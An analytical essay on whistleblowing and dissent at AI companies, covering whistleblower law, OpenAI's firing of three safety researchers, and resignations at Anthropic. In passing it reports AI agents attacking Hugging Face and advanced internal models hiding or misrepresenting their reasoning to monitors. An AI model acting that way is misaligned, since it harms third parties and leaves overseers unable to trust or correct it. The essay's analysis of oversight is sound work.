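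OpenAI's policy seems to go further than the law in one respect. AIWI noted that any employee can use the company's anonymous line for these concerns, not just those who work on critical risks. But access to the line doesn't give other employees the legal protection that those who work on critical risks have.

### Europe and the US Congress

The European Union protects a much wider group of people. Its 2019 Whistleblowing Directive covers job applicants, former employees, contractors, suppliers and shareholders as well as current staff, according to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy. It protects them when they report breaches of EU law, including the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. In late 2025 the EU also launched a secure online tool for reporting concerns about AI companies.

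EU law can also protect someone who goes to the press. To qualify, she must either have already reported the problem and seen no proper action within the legal time limit, or reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that an authority would expose her to retaliation or let someone destroy the evidence. These conditions come close to the fourth demand in the Right to Warn letter. An OpenAI researcher in Dublin could therefore have protection that OpenAI's policy does not give a colleague in San Francisco.

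However, the directive concerns breaches of law. An employee in Europe who thinks her company is taking a foolish but legal risk may have no more protection than an employee in California, and possibly less if the risk is catastrophic.

The United States has no federal law for AI whistleblowers. Older laws help in some cases, for instance if an AI company misleads its investors, but researchers may wrongly assume that these laws protect them. For example, the Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law with strong protections against retaliation, does not cover people who report only inside their company and not to the SEC.

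Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to the Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. The last category would help the evaluator most, because she could rely on it without showing that anyone had broken a rule, if she reasonably believed the danger was real and the company had not dealt with it.

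The bill had not passed by early November 2026. In late September Grassley tried to move it through the Senate by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block by objecting. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators from both parties blocked a range of other bills this way before leaving to campaign. If Congress does not pass Grassley's bill before its term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

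Its chances after that are hard to judge. Democrats won both houses in November, and many voters said AI had affected their choice. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what Congress would do about AI. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, describes interest from both parties but warns that a divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

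Congress could also change California's protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a federal proposal that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with national rules, according to one sponsor's office. The main duties Saxena lists are publishing information, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and accepting outside review. Researchers in California should check whether any final version keeps their right to report.

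### Does anyone use these channels?

There is very little public evidence about how AI companies handle reports. As of late 2025, no major AI company regularly published how many reports it received, what it did about them or what happened to the people who made them. AIWI notes that Anthropic had informally given some information about the use of its system as part of a review with METR. The company has also promised to monitor how well it follows its reporting policy, including through outside reviews. Publishing the results would be unusual among AI companies but not elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which found that 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

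The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret, like the number of objections at the nuclear regulator. The share made anonymously would be more useful. If that share fell while the total did not, it would suggest that staff had become less afraid.

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies and says a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working life harder. One person expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than open retaliation such as being fired. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the system worked. At least one former insider said their company automatically told managers when someone took training on whistleblowing.

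AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually distrustful. The interviews therefore show that some insiders distrust these channels, but not how many. A company could find out more by surveying all its staff anonymously. It could also easily correct their ignorance of the system by explaining it to everyone, though that might not remove their distrust.

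Some of the distrust is reasonable. AIWI reports that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported inside their company. That figure doesn't give the chance that an internal report will lead to retaliation, which also depends on how many people report internally. If 95 out of 1,000 internal reports led to retaliation, the chance would be almost one in ten, but if 95 out of 100,000 did, it would be about one in 1,000. Employers also can't easily punish someone who has gone straight to a regulator in confidence, because they don't know who it was.

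Anonymity inside a company can fail when few people know the facts being reported. If only three people knew that the evaluator's company had dropped the four longest tasks, the head of the project would have only three people to suspect of writing an anonymous report about it.

AIWI advises people with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer before they escalate them internally. This is sound advice for someone who might lose her job, but it can delay warnings to the company. The evaluator may not find a suitable lawyer before Thursday, and a leader who wants to hear warnings early should worry if his staff feel they need a lawyer first.

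Most people still seem to try their own organisation before going elsewhere. According to the SEC's 2021 report, about three quarters of those who received its whistleblower awards had first raised the matter internally. A journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes in Transformer that they usually raised a concern informally more than once, then tried an official channel, and went to the press only when that failed. He would rarely have met anyone whose company had listened, so his experience can't show how often internal channels work. But it suggests that by the time a researcher contacts a journalist, her company has probably had several chances to answer her.

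## When does outside contact become grounds for firing?

Safety researchers may talk to journalists, but they also ask independent evaluators to check their tests, argue about methods with people at rival companies, and send drafts to academics. If a company stopped all this, nobody outside the management chain could tell it that its tests were weak.

But AI companies also have secrets worth stealing, such as the design of a new model, which may decide which company leads the industry. In October 2026 OpenAI said that an employee who went back to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files about unreleased hardware to personal accounts, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. Apple said its own investigation had found no confidential OpenAI information. Outsiders may also lie about who they are. Business Today's *Russian pranksters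 fooled 3 senior OpenAI officials* describes a call in which the officials spoke to a man posing as a Ukrainian official about OpenAI's work with Ukraine's government.

### Five kinds of outside contact

Suppose the evaluator in the invented case posts online that her company tests its models too little. Her post may embarrass her employer, but it is an opinion and gives a competitor nothing useful. If she signed an open letter with people from other companies, she would again be giving only an opinion, and it would be harder to single her out.

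If a company asks a researcher to help METR, an outside evaluator, check the company's tests, her work is authorised. She will have to reveal confidential facts, because METR can't check much without them. But if she sends the results of cancelled tests to a friend at a research group that has no agreement with the company, she is sharing them without authorisation, even if the friend is trustworthy.

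Finally, she could report to the government, as the OpenAI whistleblowers did when they complained to the SEC. The law may then protect her even if she reveals something confidential.

The hardest cases are those in which the outside contact is only partly authorised. A company may approve of the person a researcher talks to but not of a particular document she shares, or approve of the document but not of the app she uses to send it. If her manager has told her only that she may work with METR, she has to guess which documents she may share and which apps she may use.

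### How OpenAI came to fire three researchers

Some AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had not yet joined OpenAI, led a paper urging companies to preserve researchers' ability to do this. Jasmine Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

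The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

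By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face and had agreed to let METR examine it. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property away from outside groups, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and assigned Korbak to work with METR, which brought in Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak says he talked with Greenblatt on OpenAI's own Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

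On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

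### The stated reasons

After the Journal broke the news on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, reports that the company later spoke of a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story reprinted by KJZZ, adds that OpenAI accused all three of breaking its policies more than once. The company also told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint.

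Each of the three has described a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

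Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her statement, quoted by Financial Express, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and did not remove that access when she asked. She says the inbox was mixed in with her own on her phone, and that she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

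On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said they had followed the company's working norms at the time. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. The letter made three recommendations:

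- OpenAI should keep its public commitment to embed outside safety auditors, and not use the firings as an excuse to drop it.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models.
- It should support open discussion between its own safety researchers and those elsewhere.

In a passage quoted by thezvi, they also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

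OpenAI agreed with all three recommendations, as a research leader had told staff in a memo the day before the researchers published the letter. On 9 October the company's research leaders said in a public note that the investigation had also found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but they did not explain the breach. They said that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

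The agreement is weak evidence of who is right, since OpenAI could have fired the three for good reasons or bad ones and still endorsed their advice. Opposing any of that advice would have been very awkward for the company.

### What outsiders can't tell

Both sides agree that OpenAI examined the phones and fired the three researchers, and that it accuses them of mishandling information. OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was, who received it, which written rule covered it or what the further breach of trust was. It is also not publicly known whether other employees did the same things and kept their jobs. The researchers say they never received a written explanation.

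Many people found the choice of these three suspicious because they were among OpenAI's best-known internal critics and had all recently expressed alarm in public. But researchers who work with outsiders have more chances to break a rule about outside contact. Suppose each outside conversation carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a breach. Someone who has five a year would have a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking the rule that year, while someone who has 200 would have an 18 per cent chance. An honest leak investigation would therefore implicate safety researchers unusually often, as would a dishonest one aimed at critics.

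The disappearing messages are hard to interpret too. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this use, but that using Signal was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If he is right, using them is weak evidence of leaking. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an employee leaked, and that 95 per cent of leakers use disappearing messages. If 80 per cent of innocent employees also use them, finding them raises that chance to only about 12 per cent. If 5 per cent of innocent employees do, it rises to about 68 per cent. OpenAI could have surveyed its staff to find out which figure was closer. Disappearing messages also make it harder for an innocent employee to prove what she wrote.

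OpenAI's earlier tolerance counts somewhat in its favour. While still employed there, Korbak wrote publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. OpenAI had earlier opportunities to silence them if it wanted to, though it may have stopped tolerating such statements in September.

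Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, cites the firings as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Both have a point even if OpenAI was right to fire the three, because nobody outside the company can confirm that it was.

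The effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, but the fear is plausible. If an OpenAI researcher would lose $2 million by being fired, and thinks each call to an outside evaluator has a one-in-500 chance of getting her fired, each call has an expected cost of $4,000. She will probably skip the call unless it is very important.

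### Congress, California and the new assessors

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about the firings. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI could fire them for it. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November.

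In the same letter, the lawmakers cited a New York Times report that months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. No reliable public account of such a warning existed in early October. If this account is accurate, the attack resembles the shuttle disasters more closely than it first appeared, though the employees warned about weak monitoring, not about an attack on another company.

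California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he alleges that the company tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. The suit is about the agents' attacks, and no court has yet tested its claims. But it could bring internal warnings to light, and it gives OpenAI's lawyers another reason to be careful about what the company says.

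On the same day, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, as well as conversations with its researchers and engineers. The agreements partly carry out the letter's first recommendation.

The terms also limit how assessors can use what employees tell them. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish anything that rests on an employee's account unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable.

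Suppose the evaluator worked at OpenAI and told Apollo that her manager had cancelled the longest tests. Apollo could publish this if it found the cancelled tests in the company's records. Otherwise it would need OpenAI's confirmation, so her employer would have a say in whether the public heard her warning. The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken or accidentally reveal secrets.

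All three fired researchers criticised these terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic, which had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's assessors have no access to its Slack, and the company limits whom they may talk to. thezvi agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge but welcomes the agreements as better than nothing.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's firing

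OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team. By his account, summarised by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo warning that spies, particularly from the Chinese Communist Party, could steal OpenAI's models and research secrets. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. He says human resources then gave him an official warning for doing so and called his concern about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. Before firing him, the company questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty.

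OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI told the New York Times that it appreciated his concerns and that raising them had not led to his departure.

As in 2026, OpenAI separated Aschenbrenner's concerns from his conduct, while he thought the conduct was a pretext. But Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which document he was fired for sending, so outsiders could at least debate how serious that was. In thezvi's view, those details made OpenAI look worse, which might help explain why it has said less this time. Aschenbrenner had also asked for both tighter security and outside advice, which shows that a researcher can want both.

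### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Some kinds of outside contact seem much safer. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Wang, who coined the term "pacing", put the total at 1,386 signatures and guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers.

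In September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Dario Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing. So an opinion that sounds hostile to a company's business can become its chief executive's stated position within two months.

The letter revealed no secrets, and a company could hardly fire a tenth of its staff for signing it. Agreeing with it also required fairly little of a company, because it called for government action and did not commit any company to slow down alone. Balesni and his colleagues wanted companies to give up a particular kind of model design, which could deprive OpenAI of a technical advantage, and they had to discuss that design to make their case. We can therefore infer little from OpenAI's tolerance of the letter about how it treats a researcher whose argument depends on confidential facts. Wang signed the letter and later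 lost her job, but OpenAI has not given her signature as a reason.

### What OpenAI could have done either way

The three researchers may have seriously mishandled secrets, or they may have done what everyone around them was doing. Clear written rules would have made a breach easier to prove and honest work easier to defend. It was difficult to have such rules during the Hugging Face investigation because, according to the researchers' letter, OpenAI was developing its policies while the work was under way.

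Anthropic announced a simpler rule in October, when it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access". Its employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which the company considers especially likely to leak. A researcher can check that list before a call. Balesni's proposal concerned model architectures, so even under this rule someone would have had to decide whether a general argument against a type of design counts as information about an architecture. The company should therefore name a person to answer such questions within a day and keep a record of the answers. It should also specify which messaging apps people may use and how long they must keep their messages.

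Before firing an employee, a company should tell her in writing what she shared, with whom, when, and which rule this broke, so that she can correct any mistakes in its account. If Wang did ask OpenAI's IT staff to remove her access to the inbox, their records should show it, and someone could check them in a few minutes. While a company checks an employee's answers, it can suspend her access to sensitive systems. A suspension requires much less evidence than a firing because it is easy to reverse.

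Someone who had no part in the earlier disagreements should decide whether to fire an employee. Korbak had argued that METR needed more access, and he says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. Who decided to fire him is not public. A board committee could make such decisions, but any member who had discussed the employee's proposals with him should stand aside.

Companies have good reasons not to publish the details. Saying exactly which secret someone leaked could reveal it. A public accusation could ruin a person's career and lead to a defamation suit, and the evidence may include private messages from people who haven't been accused. OpenAI says that it generally keeps employment matters private and that a public back-and-forth would not resolve anything. It could still give its reasons to the people it fired, and Balesni has publicly invited it to write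 to them.

An independent lawyer acceptable to both sides could still read the evidence in confidence and publish only whether a written rule existed at the time, whether the employee broke it, and how the company had treated others who broke it. The last point matters because a company looking for an excuse to fire a critic may find a real breach. If 40 employees had sent outsiders disappearing messages and OpenAI fired only the three who criticised it most, the breach would explain very little about why it chose those three.

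## Is keeping a dissenter always the right aim?

Clearer rules and fairer hearings might have kept some researchers from leaving AI companies. But a company can agree with most of a warning and still lose the person who gave it, and sometimes it should not try very hard to keep them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a company trains a new model on huge amounts of text, images and code before teaching it how to behave. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because it was known for its safety work, according to *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Reporter.gr's Greek account of his Wall Street Journal interview. On 8 September, after four months at Anthropic, he announced on X that he had resigned and that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

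Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he criticised the two companies for different things. He thought that staff at OpenAI had not understood how much was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. This is the argument, discussed earlier, that someone worse will build the system anyway.

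Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared, though, that the pressure to race would eventually make it skip steps. He had also come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together.

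So Coxon's objection was to the project itself. The chance that speaking up would fix the problem (*p* in the earlier arithmetic) would have been close to zero however well Anthropic listened, because no manager there could make OpenAI slow down too. Even if Dario Amodei had answered all his messages in writing, Coxon would still have had the same reason to leave.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

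The day after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more intelligent than people and was not clearly on track to get one.

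Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers can so far only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour. Amodei agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

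They agreed about the danger but not necessarily about Anthropic. "Trying its best" is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that the company was acting irresponsibly. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal guess. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, and The Next Web notes that some serious researchers think it is effectively zero.

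Their jobs may partly explain why people who shared a fear made different choices. Coxon's work made models more capable, so if he was right about the danger, he was adding to it. Hubinger's work is meant to reduce the danger. One person could therefore reasonably stay while another left, even if both gave the same estimate of the risk.

An earlier resignation from Anthropic, by the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma in February 2026, is harder to interpret. In Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), he describes constant pressure on the safety team "to set aside what matters most", and mentions bioterrorism among his concerns. But The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* quotes him as saying that the peril came from a series of connected crises, not just AI or bioweapons. He wanted people's wisdom to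 grow as fast as their power to affect the world. None of this identifies a warning that Anthropic ignored or a decision that would have kept him, so it would be wrong to count him as someone who left because nobody listened. Still, the pressure he described deserved a closer look from his managers.

### What a company gains by keeping its critics

Some of companies' reasons for keeping critics have little to do with safety. A respected critic who stays reassures regulators, recruits and investors, who may assume she would have left if things were bad. This reassurance matters more when a company is selling shares to the public, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026.

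A critic's decision to stay should reassure outsiders less if she would lose a lot by leaving. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. If the critic has a 90 per cent chance of staying at a careful company and a 30 per cent chance of staying at a careless one, her staying raises the chance that the company is careful to 75 per cent. Now suppose the company gives her shares worth several million dollars, which she will lose if she leaves within two years. Her chance of staying might rise to 95 per cent at a careful company and 85 per cent at a careless one. Her staying would then raise the chance that the company is careful to only about 53 per cent, but an outsider who doesn't know about the shares would still put it at 75 per cent.

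Shares can also affect what a dissenter says while she works there. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before he would have earned them, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers speak moderately to the press but express more fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. This is only one person's account, and two of his senior colleagues promptly said something alarming in public, although they spoke after he did, when it was easier.

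Friendships may have a similar effect, because the field is small. Three of the six members of Coxon's British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad went on to work for AI companies. A researcher who publicly calls the work reckless is also judging her friends' careers. But friends can also help a researcher speak out. Coxon asked friends for advice after deciding to leave, and people he consulted helped to spread his statements.

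Finally, debate can take the place of change. This can happen without pseudo-voice, when leaders listen, sincerely agree that the danger is serious, and carry on because a competitor would. The critic then has a sympathetic audience and can post freely online, but she hasn't changed the training schedule. The company may even get credit for its candour. Hubinger's post, which acknowledged the lack of a plan, made Anthropic look unusually honest.

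A leader who suspects this is happening could list the decisions that staff objections changed in the past year and note what each change cost the company. A long list of changes that cost nothing would suggest that the company is tolerating dissent more than using it.

### What staying has changed

Such a list would include real changes, such as Greg Brockman dropping a political donation. Curi also reports that OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Staff say they helped push the company in this direction. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. One OpenAI investor told Curi that the heads of AI companies have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

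If the investor is right, a company that made leaving very costly would also weaken the voices of those who stayed.

However, the researchers may be taking too much credit. Curi's sources also said that executives were responding to a political backlash against AI and to closer scrutiny of safety incidents. Once some regulation looked inevitable, companies had good reason to support the versions they could accept. OpenAI might have backed both bills even if none of its researchers had spoken up.

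These were also decisions about lobbying, which are cheaper to change than decisions about models. Dropping a $25 million donation saves money, while delaying a model can cost far more than $25 million. Staff also seem much less confident that they can influence decisions about models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought that researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several said their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

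An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. A sceptic would want to see costly changes like that delay, but outsiders can't tell how long it lasted, how much it cost, or whether an employee's objection contributed to it.

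Mills spoke to people who were willing to discuss internal debates with a journalist, and they may be more worried than their colleagues. Several employees called their executives out of touch, but this does not show that most staff at companies with thousands of employees would agree. The executives could also have understood the risks and reached a different conclusion. Still, the situations Mills and Curi describe can easily exist together. A researcher might help change her company's position on a bill but have no say over its next training run.

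### When the model never leaves the building

One of the debates Mills describes gives a company a much better reason to keep its dissenters. Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally. This would protect the public from misuse by customers but not from the models themselves, since unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

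Keeping a model inside the company would also mean that far fewer people could notice a problem. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw, and each person who works closely with it has a 1 per cent chance of spotting it. If 30 employees and 300 outside researchers work with the model, the chance that at least one of them spots the flaw is about 96 per cent, and it remains about 96 per cent if ten employees resign. If only the employees work with it, the chance is 26 per cent, and it falls to 18 per cent after ten resign.

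People do not notice flaws independently of one another, so the real numbers would differ, but losing an insider clearly matters more when no outsiders are looking. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, the chance that any one person spots a flaw may be falling while the number of people looking shrinks. A company that keeps its best models private therefore needs its critics more than a company that releases its models does, and it also needs to let outside assessors in.

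### What a resignation can achieve

Coxon's resignation announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, whereas Hirschman thought of exit as nearly silent, like a diner who stops coming. Coxon had at first decided only to leave, then realised that the resignation itself might be useful.

Within days of Coxon's resignation, the leaders of rival companies agreed that AI development should slow down, Hindustan Times reports. But more than a thousand employees had already asked for something similar in July, and AI agents had broken into real companies over the summer, so it is hard to say that the resignation did more than years of argument from inside. Hindustan Times compares Coxon to someone who lit a match under a pile of worrying events. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why so many earlier warnings had not spread in the same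 way. A researcher who resigns hoping to repeat Coxon's success will therefore probably be disappointed.

The colleagues who stayed may have contributed a good deal to that success by making Coxon's claim believable. His departure got the public's attention, but Anthropic could still have described him as a junior employee of four months who knew little about its safety work. That became much harder once the head of its alignment research said he was right.

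Coxon asked other researchers whether they would keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". Nolan reads this as a call to follow Coxon's lead, but it seems to have been meant for researchers who stay as well, since they could call for different conditions without resigning.

Giving up his shares helped people believe Coxon, but some supporters of faster AI development saw his exit as part of a coordinated plan to win regulations that favour the largest companies. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, admired his courage but doubted his predictions. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which might gain if Anthropic's reputation suffered, but this seems a weak reason to doubt him because he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly.

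A resignation can usually make news only once. If Anthropic trains a more dangerous model next spring, Hubinger may see test results that Coxon will not. Departures also don't necessarily persuade colleagues quickly. Coxon noticed when Daniel Kokotajlo and other safety researchers left OpenAI, but he went on working there, and when he did leave, he joined another company in the same race.

### Other work, or refusing some of it

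Whether a leader should try hard to keep a researcher depends on what would change the researcher's mind. In the invented case, if running the four dropped tests might satisfy the evaluator, losing her would be a waste. If she objects to building such models at all, a larger salary would only pay her to do work she believes is wrong. There are still several options between keeping her in the same job and losing her.

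The company could offer a worried researcher different work and so keep someone who knows its systems well. While Coxon was at OpenAI, a friend tried to persuade him to move away from pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed where he was. A manager could make the same suggestion. By September 2026 this would probably not have satisfied Coxon, who said he was leaving the industry, but it might suit someone who objects to making models more capable and would gladly help to test them.

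Reassignment can also be a polite way to get rid of a critic. If the head of the project moves the evaluator to another team the week after her message, her colleagues will assume he is punishing her, and he will have removed the person most likely to object on Thursday. She should therefore be the one who asks for the move, or at least be free to refuse it. The company should also preserve her pay and prospects, answer her original warning, and keep her among the people it asks to agree to the release.

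A researcher might instead want to keep her job but refuse one part of it. Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. A company could let people decline such work in writing, with a reason, and without losing pay. If one of 20 engineers declines, someone else can easily take over. If 12 decline, most of the people who know the system best don't want to build it, and the company's leaders should want to know that before training begins.

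When researchers are allowed to decline work, it passes to whoever is least worried, so those who decline should still see the results and be able to object to them. A company may also reasonably refuse to excuse people from some tasks. For example, if an evaluator won't test a finished model because she thinks nobody should have built it, she is withholding a check that protects the public. The company could ask her to finish the tests or hand them over properly.

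### Leaving on fair terms

If a researcher decides to leave, the company can still treat her well, and much of what it should do costs little. It should not ask her to promise silence about her concerns or threaten to take away shares she has already earned, as OpenAI's old exit agreements did. It can fairly expect her to keep its trade secrets. Coxon told Hindustan Times that he had revealed none, and had only said in public what AI researchers discuss privately.

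Shares that a researcher has not yet earned are a harder problem. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before they earn any shares, so he got none for his four months there. A company could let people earn their shares monthly from the first day. A researcher who was worried after four months would then have less reason to stay quiet until the sixth. But a rival could also lure away new staff more cheaply, and Anthropic may well think that justifies the waiting period. It could make an exception for people who leave the industry, though it would then have to decide what counts as leaving.

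Some departures may even be good for safety. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. Researchers who make such a move take their knowledge to an organisation that may one day evaluate their former employer, and their salary no longer depends on that employer's success. They would have to sell any shares in the company first, and they should probably not review work that they or their close friends did there. But a company that believes in outside testing should not treat researchers who leave to do it as disloyal.

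Before a dissenter leaves, someone outside her chain of command should ask her which of her warnings nobody has answered. The company should then answer them and send her the replies, even after she has left, leaving out only what it must keep confidential.
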